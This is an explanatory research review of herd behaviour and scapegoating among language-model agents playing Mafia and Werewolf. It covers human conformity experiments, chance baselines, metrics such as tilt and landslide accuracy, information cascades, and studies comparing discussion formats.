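# Herd behaviour and scapegoating among language-model agents in social deduction games

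## The games, the agents, and what counts as herding or scapegoating

In social deduction games, players with secret roles talk and vote to find the hidden opponents among them. The best known is Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff created in 1986 as a psychology student at Moscow State University. A minority of the players, the mafia, know one another, while the majority, the town, know only their own roles. Every day the whole group argues about who belongs to the mafia and votes one player out, which some versions call a lynching or an execution and this report calls an elimination.

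Since 2023 researchers have had large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play social deduction games. Each player is an agent, a program that sends the state of the game to a model and carries out the model's reply. Groups of these agents sometimes converge on one suspect, who is sometimes innocent. They may be following one another instead of the evidence (herding), or they may have settled on a player for a reason unrelated to guilt (scapegoating). Both terms come from research on people, and a lopsided vote is not enough to establish either.

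### One round of Mafia

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, ran Mafia with groups of 8 to 100 agents. In their 16-player game, a program secretly assigns the roles and tells the three mafia members who their partners are. Each day, every living player makes one public statement of at most 80 words, and then all of them vote simultaneously. The player with the most votes leaves the game, and a random draw settles ties. Each night, the mafia kill one town player, taking turns to choose the victim. At the start of the next day, the program publishes the eliminated player's side and the full list of who voted for whom. The town wins once it has eliminated every mafia member, and the mafia win once they outnumber the town. Many other versions begin with a night and let the mafia win as soon as the numbers are equal.

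A town player in this version has no private facts about anyone else. All the evidence is public: what players said, how they voted, whom the mafia killed, and which side the eliminated players were on.

Werewolf replaces the mafia with werewolves and usually adds special roles, above all a seer, who secretly learns one player's side each night. Blood on the Clocktower gives almost every player a different ability, has a storyteller who may give some of them false information, and lets dead players keep talking and cast one last vote. In Avalon, nobody is eliminated. Players vote on who goes on each of a series of missions, and hidden opponents on the team can make a mission fail. At the end, these opponents can still win by identifying Merlin, the player who knew who they were. Herding in Avalon would therefore show in the votes to approve teams. *SocialGym* (2026), a set of multi-agent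 games for testing language models, looks at these votes in the closely related game Resistance, comparing how often loyal players approve teams with and without a spy.

Smaller differences in the rules matter too. In the seven-player Werewolf of *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), players elect a sheriff who sets the speaking order, speaks last and casts 1.5 votes. Players may abstain, and a vote that ties twice eliminates nobody. Huang and Xiao's groups must eliminate someone every day, even without evidence. Because most players are innocent, a group with no evidence will mostly eliminate innocent players. The number of wrongful eliminations therefore means little unless it is compared with chance. Random elimination would remove a mafia member at a rate equal to the mafia's share of the living players.

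### How a language model becomes a player

*MINDGAMES* (2026), an arena where models play one another, prints the prompt, or opening message, that the program sends to a mafia player in a six-player game. The prompt gives the player's number, role and team, all the players, the names of the mafia, the actions allowed by day and by night, and the condition for winning. Its only guidance on how to play is "A Mafia member. Eliminate villagers and gain majority." The model replies in ordinary text during the discussion. To vote or kill, it gives a player's number in a fixed format that the program can read.

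Other prompts contain much more advice. *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) had agents choose between a Support strategy and an Attack strategy. Its instructions recommend Support, which includes agreeing with other players' statements, to an agent that is under suspicion or wants to avoid attention. They recommend Attack when a possible opponent is already under suspicion, so as to "take advantage of this momentum". Agents with such a prompt will join in accusations partly because the experimenter suggested it, so researchers need to read the prompt before attributing agreement to the model.

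Most designs also let the agent write something the other players cannot see. Huang and Xiao, who used Claude Haiku 4.5 with extended thinking switched off, allowed a private note of up to 40 words with each reply. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026), each agent keeps a table of its current beliefs about the other players, and its daytime statement must name a suspect and give a reason. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, the agent first picks an action in a formal notation and the same model then turns that action into speech, so a reader can compare what the agent chose with what it told the others.

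Agents can influence one another through their public statements. The two main formats are simultaneous statements, which all agents write before reading any of the others, and turn-taking, in which each agent speaks after hearing the earlier speakers. Huang and Xiao ran both. Ballots were simultaneous in both formats, so agents could not copy one another's ballots on the same day. They could only copy what others had said in their statements or how they had voted on earlier days, since those votes were published.

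A model retains nothing from one call to the next unless the program sends it again. Huang and Xiao kept each agent in a single session whose transcript grew until the game ended, and between games the agents passed on only strategy notes they had written themselves. *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024), which uses an older design, stores each agent's observations and adds a summary that the agent writes after every round. A summary may name a suspect but omit the reason for the suspicion.

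### Why agreement proves neither

An agent herds when it adopts the position of others instead of the one its own evidence supports. A group scapegoats an innocent player when it converges on that player because of a feature that is not evidence of guilt. The vote count is of little use in identifying either, as an invented game shows.

Seven players are left: Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev, Emil, Fay and Gus. Five of them, everyone but Fay and Gus, vote for Gus.

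Suppose the group eliminated a mafia member yesterday, and Gus was the only survivor who argued and voted against it. Before anyone speaks today, all five other players name Gus as a suspect in their private notes, and each cites that vote. They agree because they share a decent piece of evidence. If Gus turns out to be town, they were wrong about him, but they neither herded nor made him a scapegoat.

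Suppose instead that Ana speaks first and names Gus without giving a reason. Ben, Carla, Dev and Emil had all written down Fay because of her earlier votes, but each of them repeats Ana's accusation and votes for Gus. This is herding, even if Gus happens to be mafia.

Scapegoating can also happen without herding. Suppose Gus, a town player, writes in a stiff, formal style, and five agents say he sounds wrong without copying one another. If mafia players are no more likely than town players to write stiffly, the group has made Gus a scapegoat. Herding and scapegoating can also occur together, as when one agent objects to his style and four others take up the accusation.

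Gus gets five votes in every case. To tell the cases apart, we need to know each agent's view before it heard the others, and whether the agents would still have chosen Gus if only his style had been different.

The hardest part of the second definition is the phrase "no evidence of guilt", because whether a feature is evidence depends on who is playing. In the first games of Huang and Xiao's groups with simultaneous statements, 91% of the town's opening statements included an explicit claim to be a citizen, against 30% of the mafia's. Omitting the claim was therefore roughly eight times as common among the mafia as among the town, so it was a reasonable ground for suspicion. Later groups dropped the habit of claiming, so the omission carried almost no information. Voting against a player who omitted the claim would be good inference in the early games but close to scapegoating in the later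 ones.

Five agents running on one model are likely to share more quirks than five people would, and can choose the same name without communicating. Bailis and colleagues shuffled the order of player names at each vote because earlier work had found that agents tended to pick the first or last option in a list. Without the shuffling, a shared preference for one position in the list could have looked like consensus.

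### The human experiments behind the terms

The standard demonstration of herding in people is Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Asch seated a student among six to eight others and had everyone say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People ordinarily err on this task less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students accepted the wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices, although about a quarter of them never did so. Students erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and larger majorities had little further effect. When one other person answered truthfully, students made only a quarter as many errors.

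In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) replicated the effect in Bern with five confederates. The error rate was 33%, and still 25% when correct answers earned money.

Some of Asch's students yielded because they concluded that the others were right. Others took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves and tried to hide it. Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, turned this difference into the distinction that the field still uses. Informational conformity is following others because one takes what they say as evidence about reality. Normative conformity is following them to meet their expectations, fit in or escape disapproval.

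Deutsch and Gerard put 101 students at New York University through versions of Asch's task, with 24 judgements on which the others were unanimously wrong. Students who sat face to face with three confederates gave the same wrong answer as them 7.08 times on average. Students behind partitions, who pressed buttons and saw lights that they took for other people's answers, did so 5.92 times. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the errors that remained behind the partitions to informational influence. They then told another set of students, also behind partitions, that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Errors rose to 12.47, apparently because the prize made students feel part of a group, and seven of those 15 students mentioned, unprompted, an obligation to the other members. When students behind partitions wrote down and signed their own judgements before seeing the others', with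 no prize on offer, errors fell from 5.92 to 1.38. The conditions had only 11 to 15 students each, and many of those behind the partitions did not realise that they were anonymous, so the figures separate the two kinds of influence only roughly.

An agent in Mafia can have both motives, or at least its text can express both. Another player may know something, and agreeing with the group can help an agent stay in the game because standing apart may draw votes. The private notes help here because psychologists also separate compliance from acceptance. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* explains that someone who complies agrees in public but keeps the old opinion in private, while acceptance changes the opinion itself. If an agent names Fay in its note but votes for Gus, that looks like compliance. But the note is also generated text, and it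 may not describe what produced the ballot.

The closest human experiment on scapegoating, *Shifting Punishment on Minorities* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2023), took place in eastern Slovakia, where the Roma are a poor and widely stereotyped minority. Each participant was matched with three strangers who had each earned 8 euros. One, the Wrongdoer, could destroy some or all of the earnings of another, the Victim, but gained nothing by doing so. The third, the Scapegoat, did nothing. The participant could take money only from the Scapegoat, and paid 10 cents for each euro taken. Photographs showed whether the Scapegoat was Roma or from the Slovak majority.

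The Victim always came from the participant's own group. When the Wrongdoer did no harm, majority participants took almost nothing from the Scapegoat, Roma or not. For every euro of harm to the Victim, they took a further 0.08 euro from a majority Scapegoat and 0.16 euro from a Roma one. The gap remained even when the Wrongdoer also came from the majority, so collective blame does not explain it. Roma participants showed no such bias against majority Scapegoats.

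This definition of scapegoating is stricter than the games allow. Bauer and colleagues made sure that participants knew the Scapegoat was innocent, to rule out honest mistakes about who had done the harm. In Mafia such mistakes are normal, because a town player who votes for an innocent player usually has no way of knowing it. The Slovak participants also decided alone, so no group converged on a target. The method of changing one fact about the target and holding everything else constant does carry over to the games. Few studies of language-model agents use the word "scapegoat". More often they report that some harmless feature, such as speaking first, is associated with a higher risk of elimination, and calling that scapegoating is an interpretation.

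### Why researchers use these games

In a social deduction game the experimenter knows every role from the start, so a program can mark each vote as right or wrong and count the wrongful eliminations. In most group decisions nobody can say for certain who was right, even afterwards. *SocialGym* scores a village vote as correct if it names a living werewolf, and compares the result with that of a random vote. The games also depend on talk. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) classes Werewolf among the games where language is itself a strategy. Agents can also replay a game with the same role assignments. Huang and Xiao gave identical assignments to groups that differed only in how they held their discussions, which isolates the effect of the discussion far better than comparing unrelated games.

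Researchers can even poll agents during a conversation without disturbing it. Bailis and colleagues had their agents cast practice ballots after every utterance and kept those ballots out of the agents' memories. In one debate the seer, Ginger, exposed a werewolf named Derek, and the village split over which of the two to believe. The doctor, a town player, kept suspecting Ginger throughout Derek's defence and switched only when another player, Tyler, backed her and criticised Derek's behaviour. The practice ballots show exactly when the doctor switched, but not whether the cause was Tyler's argument or just the fact that a second player had taken Ginger's side.

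## Measuring a group's votes against chance

The chance rate is the probability that a vote cast without any information about roles eliminates a mafia member, which is m/n when m of the n living players are mafia. With three mafia among 16 players, as in the game described above, it is 3/16, or 19%, so a blind vote removes an innocent player 81% of the time. Even three wrongful eliminations in a row would occur in 48% of games if the group voted blindly and the mafia killed a town player after each one.

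The chance rate changes every day. The second day starts with three mafia among 14 players (21%) if the first vote removed an innocent player, or two among 14 (14%) if it removed a mafia member.

Individual ballots need a slightly different chance rate, because players do not normally vote for themselves. A town player choosing at random among 15 others picks a mafia member with probability 3/15, or 20%. *SocialGym* scores ballots this way in six-player Werewolf, where the chance rate was between 39% and 43%, depending on the games each model played. GPT-5-mini cast 77% of its town votes against a werewolf, while the very small Qwen3-1.7B cast 16%. *SocialGym* counts a vote for a dead player as wrong but calculates chance over living players only, so a model that loses track of who is alive can score below chance. Qwen3-1.7B's low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it reasoned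 badly about werewolves.

### The game without information

Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, solved the version in which every vote is blind. Let w(n, m) be the probability that the mafia win from a day that starts with n players, m of them mafia. Each round removes two players, one by the vote and one, always from the town, at night. Therefore:

w(n, m) = (n − m)/n × w(n − 2, m) + m/n × w(n − 2, m − 1)

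The mafia's chance of winning is 0 when no mafia are left and 1 when they outnumber the town. Suppose a game has 16 players, three of them mafia. If the town votes out a townsperson, 14 players remain after the night kill, including all three mafia, who then win 61% of games. If the town votes out a mafia member, 14 players remain with two mafia, who then win 42%. A random vote has these outcomes with probabilities 13/16 and 3/16, so the mafia win 57.6% of games and a town that votes at random wins 42.4%.

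Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) proved in *Mafia* that voting at random is the town's best strategy if nothing in the players' behaviour gives away their roles. In their procedure, all players announce a number simultaneously. The remainder when the sum of these numbers is divided by the number of players determines the target, and the whole town votes for that player. The target is random if even one player chose its number at random, and a town majority can always carry the vote. No cleverer strategy helps, because the mafia could follow it too and would then look like everyone else. The announcements have to be simultaneous because mafia members who went last could choose numbers that moved the target onto a town player.

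The proof assumes that the mafia can imitate the town perfectly. In practice, both people and language models can give away their roles, as when the town players claimed to be citizens in Huang and Xiao's first games. A group of agents can therefore beat the blind vote. It can also do worse, because the mafia votes blindly too in the solved game, while real mafia members know who is who. If 13 town players vote at random, three coordinated mafia votes may be enough to eliminate one of them.

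It is tempting to compare groups by how often the town wins. But win rates depend heavily on features of the game that have nothing to do with how well anyone plays:

- **Odd and even numbers.** One mafia member among four players wins 37.5% of blind games. Add five town players and the figure goes up to 40.6%, because an odd total favours the mafia.
- **The rule for ending the game.** If the mafia win as soon as they equal the town in number, the same recursion raises their chance with three among 16 from 58% to 83%.
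- **Group size.** Braverman and colleagues showed that the sides are evenly matched only if the number of mafia grows with the square root of the number of players. By Huang and Xiao's calculation, an even game needs about 2.6 mafia among 16 players and 6.5 among 100.

Special roles make a reference win rate harder to calculate. Braverman and colleagues found that when the group has a single detective, Mafia's equivalent of the seer, the mafia must be a fixed share of the group for the two sides to be evenly matched. Brand (2026) points out in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* that they did not prove their strategies for that game were optimal, so their results are only bounds. Most Werewolf experiments therefore have no exact win rate to compare against, although a random elimination still hits a werewolf with probability m/n.

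### Tilt and hit ratio

Huang and Xiao get round these problems by scoring each elimination instead of each game. If q is the probability that a group's vote hits the mafia, the group's tilt θ is the number that satisfies

logit(q) = logit(m/n) + θ

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Adding θ to the logit multiplies the odds of a hit by e^θ. A positive tilt means that the town does better than chance and a negative tilt that it does worse.

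With three mafia among 16 players, the odds that a random vote hits the mafia are 3 to 13, or 0.23. A tilt of 1.36 multiplies those odds by 3.9, to 0.90, which raises the probability of a hit from 19% to 47%. Huang and Xiao measured this tilt (95% interval 0.90 to 1.90) in 40 games among agents who wrote their statements simultaneously and had no notes from earlier games. The town won 31 of the 40 games, while a town voting at random would have won about 17.

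The estimate of θ is the value at which the predicted hit probabilities for all eliminations add up to the observed number of hits. The interval comes from resampling whole games, because eliminations in the same game depend on one another.

The hit ratio, a simpler measure, divides the number of mafia members eliminated by the number expected by chance, which is the sum of m/n over all eliminations. Suppose a group misses on the first day, hits on the second and misses on the third. The expected number of hits is 3/16 + 3/14 + 2/12 = 0.57, so the group's one hit gives a ratio of 1.8. In a single game that is hardly more than luck. But on the first day of 23 games with simultaneous statements, Huang and Xiao's agents hit 13 times against an expected 4.3, a ratio of 3.0.

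The drawback of the hit ratio is that it cannot exceed n/m. When half the players are mafia, even a perfect group scores only 2. The same tilt of 1.36 therefore produces lower and lower ratios as the mafia's share rises:

| Living players | Mafia | Chance rate | Hit probability at θ = 1.36 | Hit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 19% | 47% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 63% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |

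A falling hit ratio late in a game is thus no sign that the group has started to reason badly.

The effect of tilt on the town's win rate also depends on group size, since a small advantage accumulates over more votes in a larger group. When tilt is close to zero, an extra 0.1 raises the win rate by about 5 percentage points with three mafia among 16 players, and by about 8 with seven among 100.

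*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) also uses log-odds, but to describe whole games. In its small one-day version of Mafia, the logit of the mafia's win rate equals the villager's score multiplied by the difference between the mafioso's and the detective's scores. The formula predicts which combination of models will win. It has no term for the chance rate, so its values cannot be compared with a tilt.

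A tilt is an average, so very different voting patterns can produce the same tilt. In one of Huang and Xiao's set-ups with 70 players, the town's win rate was 23 percentage points higher than its tilt predicted. The votes were worst in the first ten days and better towards the end, and using a separate tilt for the endgame removed most of the discrepancy.

A tilt of zero is also ambiguous. Migdał remarks that when strangers play Mafia, they usually eliminate someone more or less at random, such as a person who is always nervous, whether mafia or not. When that person is innocent, this is scapegoating as defined here. Yet the group eliminates mafia members exactly as often as if it had drawn lots, so its tilt is zero.

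### Why herding needs two numbers

Herding is a claim about agreement, but tilt and hit ratio do not account for how many agents voted for the eliminated player. Huang and Xiao therefore separately measure landslides, which are votes where at least 75% of ballots name the same player. Landslide frequency is the share of all votes that are landslides. Landslide accuracy is the hit ratio for landslides alone, calculated as the number that hit the mafia divided by the number expected to do so by chance.

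Two hypothetical groups, North and South, each hold 100 first-day votes with three mafia among 16 players, and 20 of each group's votes are landslides. If the landslide targets were chosen at random, they would be mafia 20 × 3/16 = 3.75 times on average. North's landslides hit the mafia 10 times, for an accuracy of 2.7 times the chance rate, and South's hit 4 times, for an accuracy of 1.1. The groups have landslides equally often, but North's agents converge on something connected with guilt, while South's agreement is almost unrelated to it. Huang and Xiao found a similar contrast between simultaneous statements and turn-taking.

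South's agents may still not have copied one another, since a shared quirk could produce the same lopsided votes. Copying can also lead to accurate votes, as it did in *SocialGym*'s version of Insider. In this game, players ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word. One of them, the insider, already knows the word and must help without being noticed. When Qwen3-1.7B played the ordinary players, their questions were so weak that the insider usually had to name the word itself. One player then accused the insider, and the others repeated the accusation word for word. They put 75% of their votes on the insider, against 25% by chance. GPT-5-mini's players found the word together, which left no such clue, and put only 27% of their votes on the insider.

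The 75% threshold is hard to reach in small groups. In the previous section's invented example, five of seven players voted for Gus. That is 71%, and a landslide would have needed votes from everyone except Gus. The threshold also makes landslides harder to reach against the mafia than against innocent players. With three mafia among ten players, the seven town players cast only 70% of the ballots, so they cannot produce a landslide against a mafia member unless another mafia member joins them, which rarely happens. An innocent player can still get all nine of the other ballots. Landslide accuracy will therefore tend to fall as the mafia's share rises, even if the town reasons as well as before. Comparisons are safest between groups with the same numbers of players and mafia.

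A third measure, Huang and Xiao's bandwagon index, is the share of ballots cast for the player accused in the most statements that day. If that player is Fay and she receives eight of 16 ballots, the index is 0.5. Random voting would give her about one ballot. In Huang and Xiao's games, the index was just under 0.5, about five times the chance level.

Eight agents who had each suspected Fay from the start would also give an index of 0.5, so the index alone doesn't show that they followed one another. Leaving out the accuser's own ballot helps a little. *SocialGym* does this in Survivor and Dead Last, two games without secret roles where players also vote one another out. After one player called for a vote against someone, the others cast 65% of their ballots against that person, compared with 24% expected by chance, though they could still have had reasons of their own.

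### Innocent players with a common feature

To look for scapegoating, one asks whether groups eliminate innocent players who have some feature more often than other innocent players. The observed-to-expected rate answers this with a ratio:

observed-to-expected rate = eliminations of town players with the feature ÷ the number expected if the feature made no difference

The expected number covers only the days on which the group eliminated a town player, and adds up the share of living town players who had the feature on each of those days. A rate of 1 means the feature makes no difference to a town player's risk, and a rate of 2 means it doubles the number of eliminations among town players who have it.

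The calculation leaves out the mafia, even though this discards data, because including them can make a group look biased against a style it ignores. Suppose two of three mafia members and two of 13 town players write formally. The group votes on voting records, not style, and over 100 first days it eliminates a mafia member 48 times and a town player 52 times. Two thirds of the eliminated mafia members write formally, which makes 32, and so do two thirteenths of the eliminated town players, which makes 8, for a total of 40. Since four of the 16 players write formally, the expected number ignoring roles would be only 25, and the rate would be 40/25 = 1.6, as if the group punished formal writing. Among town players alone, the expected number is 52 × 2/13 = 8, the same as the actual number, so the rate is 1.0.

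Now suppose that 16 of the 52 eliminated town players had written formally. The rate would be 2.0, and formal writing would have put innocent players at risk. Voting against formal writers would still not be scapegoating, because formal writing is much more common among the mafia in this example and is therefore evidence that a player is mafia.

A random draw decides who speaks first, so speaking first is no evidence of guilt. In Huang and Xiao's turn-taking games, the rate for town players who spoke first was 1.72. Their program also drew a speaking order in games with simultaneous statements, where the order did not affect what anyone read. The rate for the nominal first speaker in those games was 1.00, which rules out a flaw in the calculation.

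Most features are not assigned at random. Agents who write formally may also argue differently or accuse different people, and any of these differences could be what draws the votes. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* addresses this by changing the feature and replaying the game. The study saved 30 Werewolf games at the start of every day, then reran each day with one speaker's messages reworded but their content unchanged. It also reran the days without any changes, because the model it used can give different replies to an identical prompt. In these control runs, 14.2% of the other players' votes differed from the original game, compared with about 16% when the speaker used simpler language. Without the control runs, the whole 16% would have looked like an effect of wording, but the difference between the two figures is only about 2 percentage points, and the interval around it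 includes zero.

### Polling agents before and after a message

Polls during the discussion, like the practice ballots of Bailis and colleagues, can also show whether a false accusation persuades players as well as a true one.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, collected 1,224 messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or accused them outright, drawn from 200 seven-player Werewolf games. They had 40 configurations of open-weight models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, read the games from the position of a surviving village player. The model rated the accuser and the target before each message, from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a werewolf), and afterwards reported how far each belief had moved, using a scale of the same length.

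Direct accusations moved the model's view of the target towards "werewolf" by an average of 0.98 when the accuser was a villager and 0.74 when the accuser was a werewolf. This gap might reflect some ability to recognise bad accusers, but werewolves the model already trusted were as persuasive as trusted villagers. Suspicions and accusations together produced shifts of 0.96 when they came from trusted werewolves and 0.94 when they came from trusted villagers. This would not be visible in win rates, because a town can believe a false accusation and still win.

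The second prompt includes the model's first answer to keep the model's attention on the new message. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may anchor the second answer to the first. The shifts also do not separate persuasion from conformity.

Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026), in *MafiaScope*, follow whole groups during a game. After every public message, each living agent privately ranks the others from most to least suspicious. Two numbers then describe what happened between one message and the next. K is the number of agents whose top suspect changed. D is the share of support that moved from some suspects to others:

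D = ½ × the sum, over all players, of |share of top-suspect choices after − share before|

In one of their games, when six players were alive, three agents suspected Alex most, two suspected Gray and one suspected Casey. After a message from Logan, who was mafia, four suspected Gray and two suspected Logan. Alex's share of the suspicion fell by 3/6 and Casey's by 1/6, while Gray's and Logan's each rose by 2/6. The sizes of the four changes add up to 8/6, so D is 4/6, and K is 4. After the next message, from Finley, who was also mafia, five agents suspected Gray most, and five later voted for Gray.

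If two agents swap suspects, K is 2 but D is 0, because each suspect has as much support as before. Karpov and colleagues include the mafia's rankings, but a study of herding in the town should leave them out, because mafia members already know who is guilty and may answer strategically.

Agents' private rankings of suspects predict their votes fairly well. In one batch of 30 games, agents voted for the player they had last ranked as top suspect in 176 of 204 cases (86%), against 24% expected by chance. The rankings are also noisy. When Karpov and colleagues asked the same question five times at each of nine saved moments, 47% of answer pairs disagreed, mostly during introductions and night actions. A single switch after a message may therefore just be the model answering differently when asked again, so counting switches needs the same kind of control as replaying a day.

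The wording of the question also matters. Before the vote against Gray, an agent called Bailey moved Gray to the top of its ranking. When asked separately about roles, Bailey still called Gray a villager, though its confidence had dropped from 80 to 75, and it then voted for Gray.

Asking the agents private questions could change the game, even though they keep no memory of being asked. Karpov and colleagues tested this with 240 games, half with the questions and half without. The mafia won 84 of 120 games with the questions and 89 of 120 without. Chance could easily produce this difference, but the 95% interval for the effect of the questions runs from 15 percentage points fewer mafia wins to 7 more, so 240 games are too few to exclude a moderate effect.

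## How statements are copied when agents speak in turn

An agent that speaks in turn may repeat the earlier speakers and leave out what it noticed itself. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how this can happen even when everyone reasons well and nobody minds disagreeing with the group. In its model, an information cascade begins once a person would act the same way whatever their private evidence was. From then on, nobody can learn anything new by watching what the others do.

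### A cascade among seven speakers

Suppose either Fay or Gus is mafia, with even odds, and seven town players have to decide which. Each player has noticed a different clue, which points to the right suspect 60% of the time, independently of the other clues. The players speak in a fixed order, and each names a suspect without giving a reason.

Ana goes first and names whichever suspect her clue points to, in this example Gus. Ben can infer her clue from her choice. If his own clue also points to Gus, he repeats the name. If it points to Fay, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin.

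Suppose Ben names Gus too. Carla knows that Ana's clue pointed to Gus, but Ben may only have tossed a coin. He would name Gus 80% of the time if Gus were mafia and 70% of the time if Fay were, so his accusation is weak evidence. The two accusations together put the odds that Gus is mafia at

60/40 × 80/70 = 12/7

If Carla's own clue points to Fay, it multiplies these odds by 40/60, which leaves them at 8 to 7. Gus is still the more likely suspect, so she names him whatever her clue is. Dev can see this, so he learns nothing from her statement. He faces the same choice she did and also names Gus, as do the three players after him.

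When Ana and Ben name different suspects, their clues must have differed, so Carla chooses as if she were speaking first.

If Gus is mafia, Ana and Ben both name him with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and both name Fay with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. In the other 24% of cases they disagree, and the next two players go through the same steps. The group therefore ends up in a wrong cascade with probability 0.28/(0.28 + 0.48), or 37%.

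If all seven players had written down a suspect before anyone spoke, the majority would have been wrong only when three or fewer of the seven clues were right, which happens 29% of the time. A single player is wrong 40% of the time, so players who speak in turn gain very little from the other six clues. The majority of 101 independent players would be wrong about 2% of the time, but 101 players speaking in turn would still be wrong 37% of the time.

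Cascades are also fragile. However many players have joined in, the only evidence is still the first two accusations, which give odds of 12 to 7 that the accused is guilty. A player with a contrary clue that was right 70% of the time would have good reason to disagree. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity caused by punishing dissenters or by a wish to conform, which becomes harder to disrupt the longer it lasts.

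The cascade also depends on players sharing only their conclusions. If they described their clues, the evidence would accumulate, and enough contrary clues would change the group's conclusion. Agents in Mafia do give reasons, so a discussion in turns need not end in a cascade, but it may if they copy one another's reasons as well as their accusations.

Mafia differs from the model in other ways too. Town players in the basic game have no private clues, and agents running on the same language model may misread the public record in the same way. Independent statements would then help less than we would expect from the 29%. Also, some speakers are mafia and want the group to be wrong.

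### The same games in three formats

Huang and Xiao tested how much the discussion format matters, using 7,416 games and about 1.9 million calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. They compared simultaneous statements, turn-taking and silence in nine group compositions, from two mafia among 8 players to five among 46. For turn-taking, the program seated the players in a circle and randomly chose a starting seat and direction each day. Silent groups could only vote. Except for turn-taking among 26 players, all three formats used the same role assignments, and each had 120 to 180 games per composition.

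Groups with simultaneous statements had a higher tilt than silent groups in all nine compositions. The difference ranged from 0.35, which multiplies the odds of hitting the mafia by 1.4, to 1.05, which nearly triples them. With five mafia among 46 players, the town won 70% of games with simultaneous statements and 29% of silent games.

Most of this advantage disappeared when agents spoke in turn. Turn-taking trailed simultaneous statements in seven of the nine compositions, by between 0.35 and 0.79, and clearly beat silence in only three. Huang and Xiao estimated that an even game among 16 players takes 2.6 mafia with a blind vote and 3.7 with simultaneous statements, so simultaneous statements let the town cope with one more opponent. The estimates for turn-taking and silence were 2.2 and 2.4, both slightly below the blind vote. Silence can be worse than voting at random because the mafia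 can still use their ballots and night kills.

A memory fault dropped some agents' earlier turns from their transcripts in 549 games. With those games excluded, simultaneous statements still do better than silence in all nine compositions, and turn-taking does worse than simultaneous statements in six compositions instead of seven.

A more serious complication is that the agents rewrote their strategy notes after every game, so groups in different formats also ended up with different advice. When Huang and Xiao gave groups the same notes and changed only the format, the gap between simultaneous statements and turn-taking was clear only for groups with no notes, where it was large, at 1.14 (95% interval 0.53 to 1.82). The format therefore matters for inexperienced agents, but the seven-out-of-nine result comes from groups that had adapted to their own format, and that adaptation may explain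 part of the gap.

### Copied claims

Role claims are the clearest case of copying. In the first games with simultaneous statements, most town players claimed to be citizens and most mafia players did not, which gave the mafia away. When players speak in turn, a mafia player can hear others' claims before speaking. In the first games in that format, mafia players made a claim 2% of the time when they had heard none and 39% of the time when they had heard three.

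The first-day votes were correspondingly poor. Groups that took turns voted out a mafia member once in 23 games, when random voting would have done so about four times. In 40 more games, between agents without notes, they did so four times, when 7.5 would be expected by chance. Either result could be bad luck, but groups that made their statements simultaneously voted out mafia members at about three times the chance rate in both sets of games.

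Across all the turn-taking games, an agent's probability of claiming to be a citizen depended heavily on whether someone else had already done so:

| Speaker | No earlier claim that day | After an earlier claim |
|---|---|---|
| Town | 0.5% | 41% |
| Mafia | 0.03% | 24% |

An unprompted claim was therefore about 17 times as likely to come from a town player as from a mafia player. For claims that followed an earlier one, the ratio fell to 1.7. These later claims had lost most of their value as evidence, and in a complete cascade they would have lost all of it.

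These figures probably overstate the copying. Claims were common in the early games and rare in later ones, so an agent who spoke after a claim was more likely to be in an early game, where it might have made a claim anyway. The rise from 2% to 39% is better evidence of copying because it comes only from first games.

A town player who copies a claim to be a citizen is still telling the truth and hasn't given up any belief. This is herding only in the sense that the agent follows the others' way of talking. But the effect on the group is the one Bikhchandani and colleagues describe, because listeners can no longer tell from the statement what the speaker privately knows.

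### Landslides with and without information

Huang and Xiao's central result is that landslide votes were equally common whether agents spoke in turn or at the same time, but they were closely related to the target's guilt only in the simultaneous format.

| Measure | Simultaneous statements | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a landslide | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| Landslide accuracy (1 = chance) | 2.53 | 1.08 |
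| Hit ratio on other days | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| Bandwagon index | 0.47 | 0.48 |

With simultaneous statements, most of the group's advantage over chance came from landslide votes, since its other votes were barely better than random. Landslides also account for about two fifths of the accuracy lost with turn-taking, although they happen on only about one day in seven. The rest of the loss comes from ordinary days, when groups that took turns picked the mafia less often than random voting would have. The votes of town players alone fit this pattern, finding the mafia more often than chance in all nine compositions with simultaneous statements, and clearly less often than chance in four of the nine with turn-taking.

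Huang and Xiao conclude that speaking in turn makes agents follow one another more in what they say, but not in how they vote. If agents had also followed one another more when voting, landslides should have been more frequent and the most-accused player should have received more votes, but neither happened.

On days that opened with an accusation, later statements named the accused player 84% of the time under turn-taking. With simultaneous statements the figure was 62%, even though nobody had read the accusation when writing. Agents who read the same record often suspect the same player, so hearing the accusation can account for only the 22-point difference. However, the accused player received a smaller share of ballots under turn-taking (34%, compared with 43% with simultaneous statements), and the group eliminated that player less often (on 38% of these days, compared with 53%).

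The percentages count statements that name a player and don't separate accusations from defences. Many agents seem to have repeated an accusation in public and then voted for someone else, which would be compliance without acceptance, but some of them may have been defending the player they named.

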